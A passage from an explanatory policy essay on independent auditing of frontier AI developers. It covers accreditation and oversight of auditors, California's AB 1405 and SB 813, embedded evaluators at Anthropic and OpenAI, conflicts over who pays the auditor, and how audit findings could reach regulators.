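The METR and Redwood review of the Hugging Face attack had some features of level 2 but did not cover the company as a whole.

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors partly because governments may lack the expertise, capacity and agility to do the auditing alone. The American testing centre is a good example of this problem, while AISI is a counterexample, at least on expertise. Several co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other groups that already assess AI models, so they stand to benefit if the market for audits grows, but they also know better than most people how these assessments go wrong.

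Much of the proposal is meant to keep auditors honest. They would disclose their financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry, and work on standard terms that prevent companies from shopping around for a lenient firm. A non-profit body would oversee them and could withdraw their accreditation, and the government would have final approval over its standards. The body is modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after auditors had approved the misleading accounts of companies such as Enron.

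California took up regulating auditors in 2026 with two laws, AB 1405 and SB 813. AB 1405 began in 2025 as a plan for AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would publish information about them and accept complaints. SB 813 began as a plan for the state to approve private organisations that would certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have gained some protection in lawsuits over injuries or property damage.

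A public register makes it easier to spot an auditor with a bad record. Protecting certified developers in court is riskier. It gives developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to choose the least demanding certifier, and a mistake by that certifier could leave an injured person without compensation. This approach needs an overseer that will withdraw approval from lenient certifiers.

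### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Most outside evaluators stay only for a particular test. Embedded evaluators would work inside a company for longer, so they could follow a model through training and internal use. In an essay on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting them. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

Such evaluators could catch problems that testing before release misses, but a company could meet the promise with one person who works in its office and has very little access. To make the promise testable, Anthropic and OpenAI would need to publish who the evaluators are, what they can see, whether they can report to a government without permission, and who can dismiss them.

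There is little public evidence so far of embedded evaluators working at either company. METR's report on Anthropic's research, which the company refused to give in full to a British parliamentary committee, does not by itself show that evaluators have a permanent presence there.

### Private audits as a substitute for government access

The company being audited usually pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to avoid upsetting the company. Auditors can reply that financial auditing has long worked this way, and that METR and Redwood took no fee for the Hugging Face review, only free access to OpenAI's models. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge the problem and call for urgent work on other ways to pay. One option would be to copy how New York funds its new office. Every large developer would pay into a common fund, and a regulator would choose the auditors and pay them from it.

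A company that dislikes an auditor's findings can also decline to renew the contract or not invite the auditor back, which METR and Redwood worried about too. A legal requirement like Illinois's helps, because the company must still have an auditor even if it changes auditors. Requiring a regulator's consent before a company dismisses its auditor would help more.

Auditors can fairly reply that governments lose access too. American organisations vetted Mythos 5.1 when AISI could not, so Britain would have been better off with a trustworthy private report than with nothing.

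Classified information is a harder problem for independent auditors. Without a security clearance, an auditor may misjudge how much a model would help someone make a chemical weapon. Some auditors could obtain clearances, but then the government would decide who could do the work and what they could publish. The auditors' best reply is that most of an audit does not require classified information. Checking whether staff ignored an alert, or whether a company followed its own safety framework, requires company records that government testers seldom see. A government could do the classified tests and leave the rest to auditors.

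No auditor can fine a developer or stop a release. Brundage and colleagues hope that other pressures will make audits matter. Insurers could take them into account, and governments could require them before buying a company's products. Losing government sales could be expensive for a developer with large public contracts, but it would have less effect on one that sells mainly to private customers and expects to make billions from its next model. Outsiders may also never read the full audit report, because under the proposal boards and executives would receive it, but regulators would receive it only "in some cases".

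Suppose an auditor tells Larkfield's board that the new model can break into four networks, and the board approves the launch anyway. If the contract bars the auditor from telling anyone else, California will probably not learn that Larkfield has broken its framework. A law could require the auditor to send such findings to the attorney general. She would then have evidence for a case under SB 53 without access to the model. If Larkfield had also claimed to be following its framework, she could seek a second penalty for the false statement.

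Members of Congress are considering a national audit requirement. Reuters mentions a proposal that would make developers of the most powerful models submit them for independent security audits. A national law would prevent companies from avoiding audits by moving between states, but it would do little to stop an unsafe release unless auditors had to report failures to someone who could act on them.
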